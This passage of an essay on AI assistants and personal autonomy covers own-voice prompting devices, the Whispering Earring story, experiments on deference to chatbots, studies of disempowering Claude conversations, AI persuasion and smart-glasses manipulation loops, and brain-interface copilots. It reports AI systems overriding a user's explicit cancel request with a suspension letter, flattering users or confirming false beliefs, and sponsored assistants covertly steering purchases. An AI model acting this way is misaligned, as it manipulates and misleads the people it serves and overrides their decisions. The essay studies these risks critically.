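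Fang and colleagues illustrate the result with three scenes. In one, the user reaches for a can of soda and hears their own voice say, "My body deserves better than this." In another, the voice tells the user to put the phone down and return to work, and later suggests a break. In the third, the user asks for a promotion and the boss refuses. As the user hesitates, the voice supplies an argument about managing project deadlines, which the user repeats with more detail. Fang and colleagues say that Mirai reframes a situation rather than actively assisting. The promotion scene does not fit that description because the voice gives the user a point to make.

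These scenes are demonstrations, with no accompanying user study. The prototype was an ordinary webcam with Bluetooth headphones. Fang and colleagues measured its delay, which averaged less than one second over 100 interactions. That figure excludes network delays and apparently also the two seconds needed to fill a batch of pictures, so outside a laboratory a user might open the soda before hearing the voice.

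The evidence for using the wearer's own voice comes from other work. In an earlier study by Fang's group, people who heard coping advice in a copy of their own voice felt more positive about bad past events and reported more confidence and motivation. Fang and colleagues also cite research in which hearing a calmer version of one's own voice reduced anxiety during arguments between couples. But those results do not show what happens when a voice comments on someone's choices all day. Fang and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether Mirai changes people's behaviour or their sense of who they are, and whether users get used to it and stop responding.

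There is a good case that Mirai could increase personal control, because the user chose the goal and the voice helps them keep to it when they would otherwise act out of habit. But users are also entitled to change their minds, for example by deciding to have a can of soda after all. "I'll stick with the apples" in the wearer's own voice sounds like a decision already made, whereas a suggestion in a stranger's voice is easy to recognise as somebody else's opinion. The wearer also has no easy way to check that the prompts still serve the goal they set and not one that the supplier has added.

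### The price of a clear start and stop

A device that works only when the wearer presses a button can help only when the wearer knows they want help. People don't press a button to be talked out of a soda, and a mechanic about to fit a part backwards without realising it wouldn't press one either. Pressing a button also takes time and attention, which is part of what made The Pen tiresome when its camera failed.

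An always-on device avoids that drawback, but it has to watch and listen even when it isn't speaking. While Mirai is silent, its camera is still running and a model is still describing the scene, including anyone else in it. Fang, Zulfikar and colleagues (2025), in *The Goldilocks Time Window for Proactive Interventions in Wearable AI Systems*, acknowledge that wearable assistants can become intrusive and make people dependent, and they propose that a system should adapt when it steps in to the situation. Better timing could make the interruptions more welcome, but the system would still need to observe the person to find the right moment.

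A compromise would be an assistant that may speak unprompted, but only during a session with a clear start and end. A student could put on something like The Pen, press it once, and let it point out mistakes until the end of the study session. This would give The Pen's participants both things they asked for, though nobody in that study tried it. The assistant would also collect data about other people only during the session.

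Whether taking a device off is still a good way to stop it depends on what else the device does. The Pen is only an assistant, so a user who takes it off loses nothing else. Someone listening to music through AirPods has to give up the music too or look for a setting, and a person whose hearing aid included an assistant would lose its help with hearing. A kitchen speaker isn't worn, so its owner can switch it off or carry it to another room, but a guest would have to ask.

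## Constant good advice and the habit of deferring to it

An assistant that speaks unprompted all day will sometimes be wrong, and its supplier may have interests of its own. Critics have a harder time objecting to an assistant with neither fault. In 2012, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote a very short story about such an assistant, "The Whispering Earring", which readers now apply to AI assistants. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring* disputes the story's apparent moral, which it summarizes as a warning against handing one's agency to a machine that seems benevolent.

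### The story and its argument

Scott Alexander's blog post *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012) tells the story of a small topaz earring buried under gold in the treasure vaults of an invented land. When someone puts it on, it whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats the suggestion, and from then on it advises her whenever she has a decision to make. It is always right, in that its advice may not be the best possible but is always better than what she would have thought of herself. Its only goal is her happiness, so it recommends doing her job badly and going home to bed if that would make her happiest. A chronicle records 274 wearers, none of whom regretted following the earring's advice, and everyone who disobeyed it was sorry.

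At first the earring advises only on major decisions, such as whether to become a soldier. As it gets to know the wearer, it moves on to bedtimes and breakfast. Finally it switches to a language of hisses and clicks that each stand for a single muscle movement, and with practice she responds to them as automatically as people jump at a loud noise. She usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large, happy family.

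A visitor named Kadmi Rachumion investigates the earring and confirms that its first advice is always to remove it. Priests admit to him that in the brains of dead wearers, the neocortex, which people use for reasoning and planning, has wasted away and the parts that handle reflexes have grown. He wears the earring for two hours, questions it, takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

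The story's argument has three premises:

1. The earring's advice is always better for the wearer than her own decision would have been.
2. Following the advice becomes a habit and then a reflex.
3. A wearer who follows it by reflex is well off but is no longer the one deciding.

If all three are true, a device can take away personal control without ever giving bad advice. This is bad for the wearer only if we also assume that deciding for oneself matters apart from the results. In the story, the main support for that assumption is the earring's first whisper, that the wearer would be better off without it. If the earring is never wrong, this was true of every wearer, despite the money and the family.

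This is hard to reconcile with the chronicle. Everyone who kept the earring on disobeyed its first piece of advice and so should have regretted it, but Alexander describes no such regret. A commenter on the post suggested an explanation. The advice only has to be better than what the wearer could decide by herself at the time. If her judgement would have improved with practice, but the earring prevents this, taking it off could have been the best choice in the long run.

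### When the advice is wrong

The first premise holds in the story because Alexander stipulates it. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, doubt that any machine could meet that standard in moral matters. People disagree about which ethical theory is correct, so any system will give some of them advice they think is wrong. Designers also make mistakes and may favour their own interests.

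It matters what people do when a real adviser gives bad advice. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough checking. It leads people to do the wrong thing because the system recommended it, or to fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied reliance on a chatbot in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

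In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles each in a laboratory. One group of 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o on the same screen as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It added a short explanation to each answer.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly | Followed the chatbot after consulting it |
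|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | – |
| Chatbot right | 71.0% | 92.7% |
| Chatbot wrong | 31.5% | 79.8% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. Shaw and Nave report a Cohen's h of 0.81 for the gap between 71.0 and 31.5 per cent. Cohen's h measures the distance between two proportions (h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂), and researchers conventionally treat 0.8 as large. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

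Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning. They think it goes further than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether. The scores can't show that deliberation stopped, because someone who read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing would give the same wrong answer as someone who copied it.

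The figure of 79.8 per cent also overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of that influence, because it leaves out the mistakes people would have made anyway.

Deferring to a fairly good adviser can still raise people's average score, even though they do worse than they would have done alone whenever it is wrong. The experiment therefore does not show that people should have ignored the chatbot. If the chatbot is right on a share q of the puzzles, its users' expected score is 71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) per cent, which is higher than the 45.8 per cent for people working alone once q passes about 0.36. With a chatbot that is wrong half the time, the average is about 51 per cent. The calculation assumes that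 people would rely on the chatbot to the same extent whatever its record.

Shaw and Nave's later experiments added time pressure, and then payment for correct answers with feedback after each one. Neither removed the effect, though payment and feedback may have weakened it. Experience may not protect people much either. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the online group 75.5 per cent, though some of these errors would have happened without the AI. Adding written reasons to the AI's suggestion made people more likely to share its mistakes, which counts against Erler and Müller's proposal that an AI adviser should justify each recommendation in detail.

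### From advice to habit

These experiments also bear on the second premise, because they suggest that an adviser doesn't have to be perfect, or even very good, for people to defer to it. Alexander's wearers come to follow the earring after long experience of its being right, but Shaw and Nave's participants followed a chatbot that was wrong half the time within a single session.

A session of seven puzzles cannot show a habit forming. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months and test them with and without the AI. Shaw and Nave cite work of this kind on endoscopy, in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI's recommendations became worse at diagnosis without it. This supports the idea that an unused skill fades, but it doesn't show that reliance spreads from one kind of decision to another, as it does in the story, from careers to breakfast.

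An ear-worn device that uses ordinary speech cannot reach the last stage. By the time it had named a muscle and said how far to contract it, the wearer would usually have finished the movement. Spoken advice about what to say or buy is slow enough for the wearer to reject, at least in principle.

### Is the wearer still deciding?

Some readers of the story accepted the first two premises and saw nothing wrong with the result. One asked why it should matter who was living the successful life, as long as somebody was. Alexander asked in reply whether that reader would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals and then lived a similar but better life.

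*Contra The Usual Interpretation* challenges the third premise instead. If being the same person depends on how your mind functions, not on the material it runs on, the wearer may survive in the earring. The essay compares this with Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me", in which people carry a jewel that learns to mirror their brain and eventually replaces it. One weakness of the comparison is that Egan's jewel learns to do what the brain would have done, while the earring is valuable because it does something better. If the earring's choices regularly differ from the ones the wearer would have made, it is at least not copying her way of deciding.

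Alexander's detail about the brain makes the third premise look more secure than it is. Another reader complained that the detail gave everyone an obvious reason never to put the earring on, and imagined a subtler device, glasses that make dishonest people look dishonest and salad taste wonderful. Someone wearing the glasses would still feel that she was making every choice. Such a device is closer to what a real assistant might do, and it makes the loss much harder to detect.

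In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain, two of the four authors, gave Anthropic as their affiliation. They define an exchange with an AI as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentically their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Deferring to the AI does not count in itself. Losing a skill such as navigating by the stars counts only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values.

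A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which the AI might distort the user's picture of reality, and ones in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings came within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since the model could rate a case moderate when a human rated it mild and still meet it.

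Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorting reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates of moderate or severe potential of any kind ranged from about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, to about 5 per cent for both society and culture and healthcare and wellness, to below 1 per cent for software development, which made up some 40 per cent of all use.

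In the relationship conversations, some users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner or a date, and the AI supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. A few users later regretted sending these messages and told the AI things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may never go back and say so. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret. The chronicle's record of wearers who never regretted obeying would therefore be poor evidence about a real device.

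Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The timing roughly matches the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. A shift towards riskier topics doesn't fully explain the rise, because rates also rose within those topics.

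Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on the AI's advice against their own values, but not when they appeared to have come to believe something false. People seem to mark an AI down only once they notice the harm. This matters because developers use people's preferences to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic trains to predict which replies people will prefer, and found that using it to select replies did not reduce the disempowering ones or substantially increase them.

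In many of these conversations, unlike in the story, the AI was flattering people or confirming false beliefs. The users who sent the AI's messages word for word come closest to the earring's wearers. Their cases show that some people will let an AI make very personal decisions for them, and sometimes feel afterwards that the decisions were somebody else's. The study can't show whether consistently good advice would have the same effect.

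### From a screen to the ear

Shaw and Nave's experiments and the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied all involved an AI on a screen. They give some reasons to expect people to respond differently to a voice in the ear, but neither study examined that.

An always-on earpiece can give advice that nobody asked for. In the first puzzle experiment, people didn't ask the chatbot about nearly half of the puzzles. If they had heard its answer to every puzzle and followed it at the same rates, they would have scored about 93 per cent when the chatbot was right and at most 20 per cent when it was wrong. This estimate probably exaggerates the effect, since people who are sure of their own answer may ignore an interruption. A wearer used to hearing warnings may also mistake silence for a sign that all is well, which is the second kind of error in automation bias.

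Speech also gives the wearer less chance to check the advice, because a spoken answer doesn't stay on a screen and often comes while another person is waiting for a reply. A voice may also make the adviser seem more like a person. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, list voices and conversational turn-taking among the cues designers use for this purpose. They add that people may respond to a system as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer. There is little evidence on worn devices, but *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites research on wearable guidance in which direct instructions led people to go along with the system, unless the designers had written the prompts to make them reflect.

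Other features of a worn device could weaken deference. Nobody can copy and paste from an earpiece, so a wearer who wants to use a long script has to remember it and say it aloud, and may change the wording. Wearers can also notice mistakes about the physical world quickly. A cyclist who follows wrong directions soon sees that the street is a dead end, whereas someone who accepts a wrong answer to a puzzle may never find out. A wearer who is tired of advice can also usually take the earpiece out.

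### What defenders of the adviser can say

People have always relied on advisers they trust. Erler and Müller give the example of Theodore, who wants a decent pension but doesn't want to learn to invest. Nobody would criticise him for leaving most investment decisions to a financial adviser, human or artificial. They concede that moral decisions are different, because someone who could only repeat a device's reasons for a serious ethical choice would have failed to develop an important part of themselves.

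A human adviser also usually covers one subject and is available for only part of the day. Sharma and colleagues point out that doctors have great potential to disempower patients, because they influence both patients' treatment and their understanding of their own health. They add that medical institutions respond with ethical training and principles that protect patients' autonomy. The comparison with trusted advisers leaves open what would protect the autonomy of people whose device advises them on everything all day.

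Erler and Müller also consider the theory that an external object can become part of someone's mind. On one version, the object must be reliably available and easy to use, and the person must accept its information more or less automatically. An ear-worn assistant could meet these conditions better than a phone, and its advice would then count as the wearer's own thinking. But critics of the earring worry about this automatic acceptance. The theory is also controversial, and it implies that a software update from the supplier would alter the wearer's mind.

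Lara and Deckers propose a different kind of adviser, a "Socratic" assistant that prods users to work out sounder opinions for themselves. They object to obeying even a well-designed moral machine, partly because it would end moral progress. In the nineteenth century many people held views about slavery and women that few would defend today. Had everyone obeyed a system built on those views, nobody could have changed them. People would have lost collective control, possibly without any individual user noticing. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that AI could improve on human teaching only if it strengthens people's capacity to decide reflectively. The magazine Nautilus published an account of the idea as a voice assistant, "SocrAI", that nobody had yet developed commercially.

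A Socratic earpiece would avoid the earring's main danger, but it would help less when time is short. The job candidate in the first example has two seconds to answer, too little time to discuss what she values. Questions can steer people too, since whoever chooses them decides which considerations come up. How much people learn from talking to an AI is also uncertain. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe false claims but gave them no lasting skill at spotting new ones. Those conversations aimed to persuade, so a Socratic assistant might do better. It may still be hard to sell, because Sharma and colleagues' evidence suggests that people often like being told what to do.

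Finally, a wearer might choose to defer. Adults sometimes knowingly hand authority to others, and Sharma and colleagues do not treat this as a problem in itself. But her initial choice may not justify deferring years later, when the habit has shaped the judgement she would use to reconsider it.

The assistant might also hold her to the earlier choice. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that let a picture of the user built from past conversations override the user's current request. In an experiment with 360 people, one version of the assistant wrote a letter suspending an arrangement when told to cancel it. Of the people who received that letter, 75 per cent sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction instead, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent did what they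 had asked for. When an assistant disagrees openly, the user at least knows there is something to overrule.

One of Alexander's readers proposed that anyone who owned the earring should wear it for a day or two each week and follow its advice, but take it off for a month if it ever recommended something without a plausible reason. Like the short sessions with The Pen, this rule gives the wearer regular practice at deciding without help. It works only while she can still tell a plausible reason from a poor one, and she would have to follow it even in weeks when the earring advised her not to.

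## Smart glasses and wristbands that adapt to the wearer's reactions

Even an adviser with no interests of its own can weaken people's judgement if they always defer to it. The company that runs an assistant built into glasses could also sell advertisers influence over what the wearer buys or believes, and use the glasses to check whether each attempt was working. Since the 1990s, Louis Rosenberg has researched augmented reality, which adds computer-generated sights and sounds to a person's experience of the real world. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), he warns that such influence could become the most effective form of targeted manipulation yet. How far his warning applies today depends partly on what the devices can sense.

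### How the glasses and the wristband work together

The Meta Ray-Ban Display has a camera, microphones, speakers and a small colour screen in the right lens. Telekom's *Launch* (2026), which announces the German phone company's sale of the glasses, lists live captions, translations, directions and answers about the wearer's surroundings as features. The glasses come with a wristband, the Meta Neural Band, which detects small finger movements. A tourist looking at a menu could start the assistant with one of these movements and ask aloud what a dish contains. The camera captures the menu, and the answer appears in the lens. The glasses need a phone, Meta's app, a Meta account and an internet connection.

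When someone decides to pinch two fingers together, nerves carry the command to muscles in the forearm, which produce small voltages as they contract. Electrodes in the wristband detect these voltages through the skin, a technique called surface electromyography (EMG), and a neural network matches the pattern to a gesture or a letter. The hand can rest at the wearer's side, and Meta's *Control Shift* explains that people can write messages with a finger on a desk or a leg. The band detects commands to the muscles, so it can't read thoughts the wearer keeps to herself.

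In a 2025 *Nature* paper, quoted in *Meta Shows Off Its Promised Mind-Reading Wristband, After Canceling Its Brain-Computer Interface*, Meta's researchers report median speeds of 0.66 targets a second in a navigation task, 0.88 gestures a second and 20.9 words a minute for handwriting. According to heise online's *Meta turns the wrist into a computer interface*, Meta trained the model on data from more than 6,500 people, so a new user can start without calibrating the band. Scimex's *Could you swap your mouse and keyboard for a smart bracelet?* puts typing on a phone at about 36 words a minute. Adapting the model to one person's handwriting improved decoding by up to 16 per cent. Even if that translated entirely into speed, the wearer would write only about 24 words a minute.

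The band therefore carries little information. If each gesture were one of eight equally likely options, 0.88 gestures a second would convey at most 2.6 bits a second. The camera and microphones take in far more, most of which the wearer did not decide to send. A pinch is an active command, but the camera could passively record which shelf she stopped at.

Meta first sold the Ray-Ban Display glasses in the United States on 30 September 2025, at $799 with the wristband. Meta's *CES 2026* (2026) reports that the company paused its plans for other countries because it could not make enough glasses. Heaney's *Meta Ray-Ban Display Gets New Features, Online Ordering & International Launch* (2026) reports that sales began in Britain and Canada in September 2026 and were set to begin in France, Italy and Germany on 13 October, at €899. The handwriting feature has moved from early access to general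 release, according to IlSoftware.it's *Meta Ray-Ban introduce la scrittura virtuale sugli occhiali smart*, which also says the continuous collection of muscle signals remains an open privacy question. Buyers who don't want a camera can choose the Ray-Ban Meta Audio frames, described in CNA Luxury's *Meta’s latest smart glasses range puts wearability at the centre* (2026).

### The AI Manipulation Problem

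Rosenberg explains his argument with a thermostat. The homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the thermostat turns the heater on or off until the room reaches the target. In what he calls the AI Manipulation Problem, the wearer takes the place of the room. A paying sponsor sets the target, such as getting her to buy a certain product. The system then repeats four steps:

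1. It tries to influence her.
2. It detects her reaction.
3. It changes its tactics in response.
4. It tries again, until it reaches the target.

Smart glasses and wristbands that adapt to the wearer's reactions form a closed loop, as adaptive deep brain stimulation does, but they act through sight and hearing instead of electric current.

Suppose a manufacturer pays the assistant's supplier for each sale of its €300 vacuum cleaner. The wearer is in a shop and plans to spend about €150.

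| Exchange | What the assistant tells her | What the glasses pick up | What an ordinary web page would pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The €150 model is fine, but the €300 one cleans better | She says "hm" in a flat voice and keeps hold of the cheaper box | She didn't click |
| 2 | The dearer model has a five-year guarantee, the cheaper one two years | She picks up the dearer box and tells her husband that their last one broke early | She spent longer on the product, but not what she told her husband |
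| 3 | The dearer model costs €60 per guaranteed year, the cheaper one €75 | She carries it to the till | She bought it |

Everything the assistant told her could be true, but it steered her by choosing which facts to mention according to how she reacted, and it never mentioned the sponsor. A salesperson on commission might do much the same, but she can see that he works for the shop, and his contact with her ends when she leaves. The assistant's supplier could record that arguments about durability work on her and use them next month to sell her a car. Rosenberg uses the term "continuity asymmetry" for the way the system collects information about her while she learns nothing about it.

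His own example requires much more than today's glasses can do. A man in a coffeehouse overhears a couple at the next table praising their new car. The couple are computer-generated, and the system inserted them while he was looking elsewhere. The system tracks his gaze, pupils, breathing and blood pressure, and when he shows interest in a remark about the engine, it makes the couple talk more about performance.

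Telekom's description of the Meta Ray-Ban Display mentions no eye tracker. Heaney describes a planned feature that will show a realistic avatar of the wearer in video calls and infer its facial expressions entirely from the microphones. That suggests the glasses have no camera pointed at the wearer's face. The glasses also cannot make an artificial couple pass for a real one. Rosenberg distinguishes smart glasses, which annotate what people see, from "true" augmented reality, in which people accept virtual objects as part of their surroundings. In early experiments, a delay of 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could break that illusion.

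The vacuum-cleaner scene is much closer to present hardware than the coffeehouse scene. It needs a camera, a microphone and a capable AI model. However, Rosenberg is describing what companies could do with such devices, and his chapter gives no example of a supplier doing it. Eye tracking is also coming to lighter devices. CNA Luxury reports that Meta's VR Glasses, due in spring 2027, will respond to the wearer's gaze. They weigh about 100 grams and connect by cable to a separate computing unit.

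### Does AI persuade people better than people do?

The best recent evidence comes from text chats. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the team work at Oxford University or the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They released the preprint in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, then retitled it and added a follow-up survey.

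In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

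| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive.

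In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues trace most of the AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplied. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since people mostly failed to notice when claims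 were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

These results support one part of Rosenberg's argument much better than the rest. He warns that an AI could overwhelm someone with facts that they have no time to check, and something like that seems to have happened. But his main concern is a system that watches people's reactions and adjusts. The AI in these experiments could respond to what people typed but could not see or hear them, and the researchers did not compare it with one that ignored their replies. They also did not test speech, or glasses, earpieces or any other wearable.

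An assistant in a pair of glasses might lose some of the advantage that AI has in text. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply would take about two minutes to say aloud, and few shoppers would listen that long. Speech is still more than four times as fast as the debaters' writing, so the AI would not necessarily lose its whole advantage over them. It could also gain by speaking just as the wearer reaches for a product. Text experiments can't show whether that timing would make up for saying less.

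The damage such a system could do depends partly on how long its influence lasts. At the September 2026 follow-up, a median of ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Fading hardly matters to a sponsor who wants one sale, because the wearer has already paid. Lastingly changing someone's politics would probably take repeated conversations, which an assistant worn all day has many chances to start. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition would sustain the effect or make it grow.

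### Limits on the loop and the case for sensing

Rosenberg's most direct proposal is to ban real-time feedback loops in which AI agents adjust to a person to persuade them more effectively. He would also stop suppliers from keeping the behavioural data that the glasses need from moment to moment. He would limit suppliers' use of emotional data and require them to tell people when a device is monitoring their emotions. Virtual products placed in a scene as advertising would have to look different from real ones, perhaps by glowing, and AI salespeople would have to name their sponsor. He would also ban agents that copy a user's face, voice or mannerisms to gain trust.

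The data-deletion rule would stop the supplier from using a tactic that worked for vacuum cleaners to sell cars, but it would not prevent the three exchanges in the shop. It would also need an exception for the personal handwriting data that make the wristband more accurate. The ban on copied voices would cover Mirai, the prototype that speaks in the user's own voice, even though its users choose the goals. On disclosure, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Naming the sponsor might do more, because the wearer would learn why she is hearing about one vacuum cleaner and not another.

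A broader objection is that disabled people may depend on the same kind of sensing. *MyoGestic* describes a muscle-sensing bracelet for people who have lost the use of their hands. One virtual hand on a screen shows a movement for the person to attempt, and a second shows the software's estimate of what they are attempting. The person watches the second hand and tries again. This is also a feedback loop around a human being, meant to help that person regain a way of acting. Live captions need a microphone that picks up other people's speech, and a deaf wearer might want it on all day.

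Safety is another reason to let a device react to its wearer. Heaney reports that Meta is adding directions for cyclists. A navigation system tells the cyclist where to turn, detects that she has missed the turning, changes the route and tries again. If it didn't go through all four of Rosenberg's steps, the cyclist would be worse off, perhaps in heavy traffic. In Imagining the Digital Future's *AIs Are Not Jobsian Bicycles of the Mind*, Rosenberg separates tools, which amplify what a person does, from prosthetics, which form a loop around the person and influence them in return. On that definition navigation is a prosthetic, so the loop alone doesn't make a device dangerous.

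His proposed ban avoids this problem because it covers only loops that aim to persuade. It would be harder to apply to a device that did both jobs. Suppose the navigation system sends the cyclist along a route that takes two minutes longer because it passes a sponsor's café. She still reaches the destination she chose, but the detour serves the sponsor's goal. She would have no reason to suspect this, because the directions would sound the same without a sponsor.

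The supplier could add that second goal. Meta already makes smaller choices of this kind. Heaney notes that the glasses at first could not mirror notifications from a wearer's other phone apps. Later they could mirror all of them but not a selection, and Meta then announced a way to choose. Meta will also decide which outside apps to recommend in a new menu. Both choices limit the wearer to the options Meta gives her, though neither is sinister. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

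A more obedient AI would not solve this, because it might already be following the supplier's instructions perfectly. The cyclist can take off the glasses in a second to avoid further suggestions, but she still won't know who paid for the last one. An auditor would need to see the sponsor's contract and the supplier's instructions to the model to find out.

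## Brain interfaces in which AI completes the movement

Some experimental brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) share control between the user and an AI system, because the brain signals they read are too poor to guide a cursor or a robot arm accurately. The AI guesses what the user is trying to reach and helps move the cursor or arm toward it. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested such a system, which they call a copilot, in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

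### The UCLA copilot

The UCLA interface needs no surgery. The user wears a cap of electrodes that record the brain's electrical activity through the skull, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Each electrode picks up the blurred activity of a great many brain cells, along with interference from blinks and muscles.

The decoder has two stages, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A neural network first picks out patterns related to the movement the user intends. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking something through noisy measurements, then predicts the next step from the movement so far and corrects the prediction. For a single quantity such as speed, the correction is:

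new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1, and the filter makes it smaller when the measurements are noisier. If the filter predicts a cursor speed of 10 mm a second, the brain signal indicates 20 mm a second and K is 0.2, the new estimate is 12 mm a second. The decoder also keeps adapting to the user during use.

The copilot is another AI system that works with the decoder's output. In *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (Hart, 2025), Sangjoon Lee, one of the engineers, says it infers the user's goal from the surroundings (such as video of the robot arm), the task's dynamics, the history of control and the decoder's latest estimate. It does not track the user's eyes.

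UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a test of the system with four people, three without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down. In one task, they moved a cursor to eight targets on a screen and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robot arm to move four blocks on a table to specified positions.

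All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the rate of hitting targets rose 2.1-fold in the unimpaired participants and 3.9-fold in the paralysed man. He could not complete the arm task without the copilot, but with it he succeeded 93 per cent of the time, taking about six and a half minutes according to UCLA Samueli. Hart writes that the copilot improved participants' performance "nearly fourfold", but only the paralysed man improved that much.

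The comparison is good evidence that the copilot helped these four participants, because they worked both with and without it, but it is weak evidence about patients in general. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, points out that the study had only one patient and that the tasks were not designed to resemble daily life. That patient was paralysed from the waist down, which usually leaves the arms working, so he is not among those who most need a robotic arm.

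The UCLA engineers want to avoid surgery, and in 2025 they judged that the risks and costs of implants still outweighed the benefits. The case for implants has since strengthened. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years.

### How a person and an AI share one movement

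In shared autonomy, the user's decoded command and the AI's own estimate of the goal combine into one action. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes continuous blending of the two as a common approach, and *SAPS* (2026) credits the roboticists Dragan and Srinivasa with formalizing it. The simplest rule is:

u = (1 − a)·u_user + a·u_AI

Here u_user is the movement the user commands, u_AI is the movement the AI proposes, and a is the AI's share, from 0 (the user alone) to 1 (the AI alone). Suppose the user aims right, written (1, 0), and the AI guesses that the goal is straight up, (0, 1). If a is 0.3, the result is (0.7, 0.3), which is 23 degrees away from where the user aimed. If a is 0.8, the result is (0.2, 0.8), which is 76 degrees away and nearly what the AI proposed.

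The same rule gives the outcome if the user tries to refuse:

| What the user does | Movement when a = 0.3 | Movement when a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Aims right, (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Stops commanding, (0, 0) | (0, 0.3) | (0, 0.8) |
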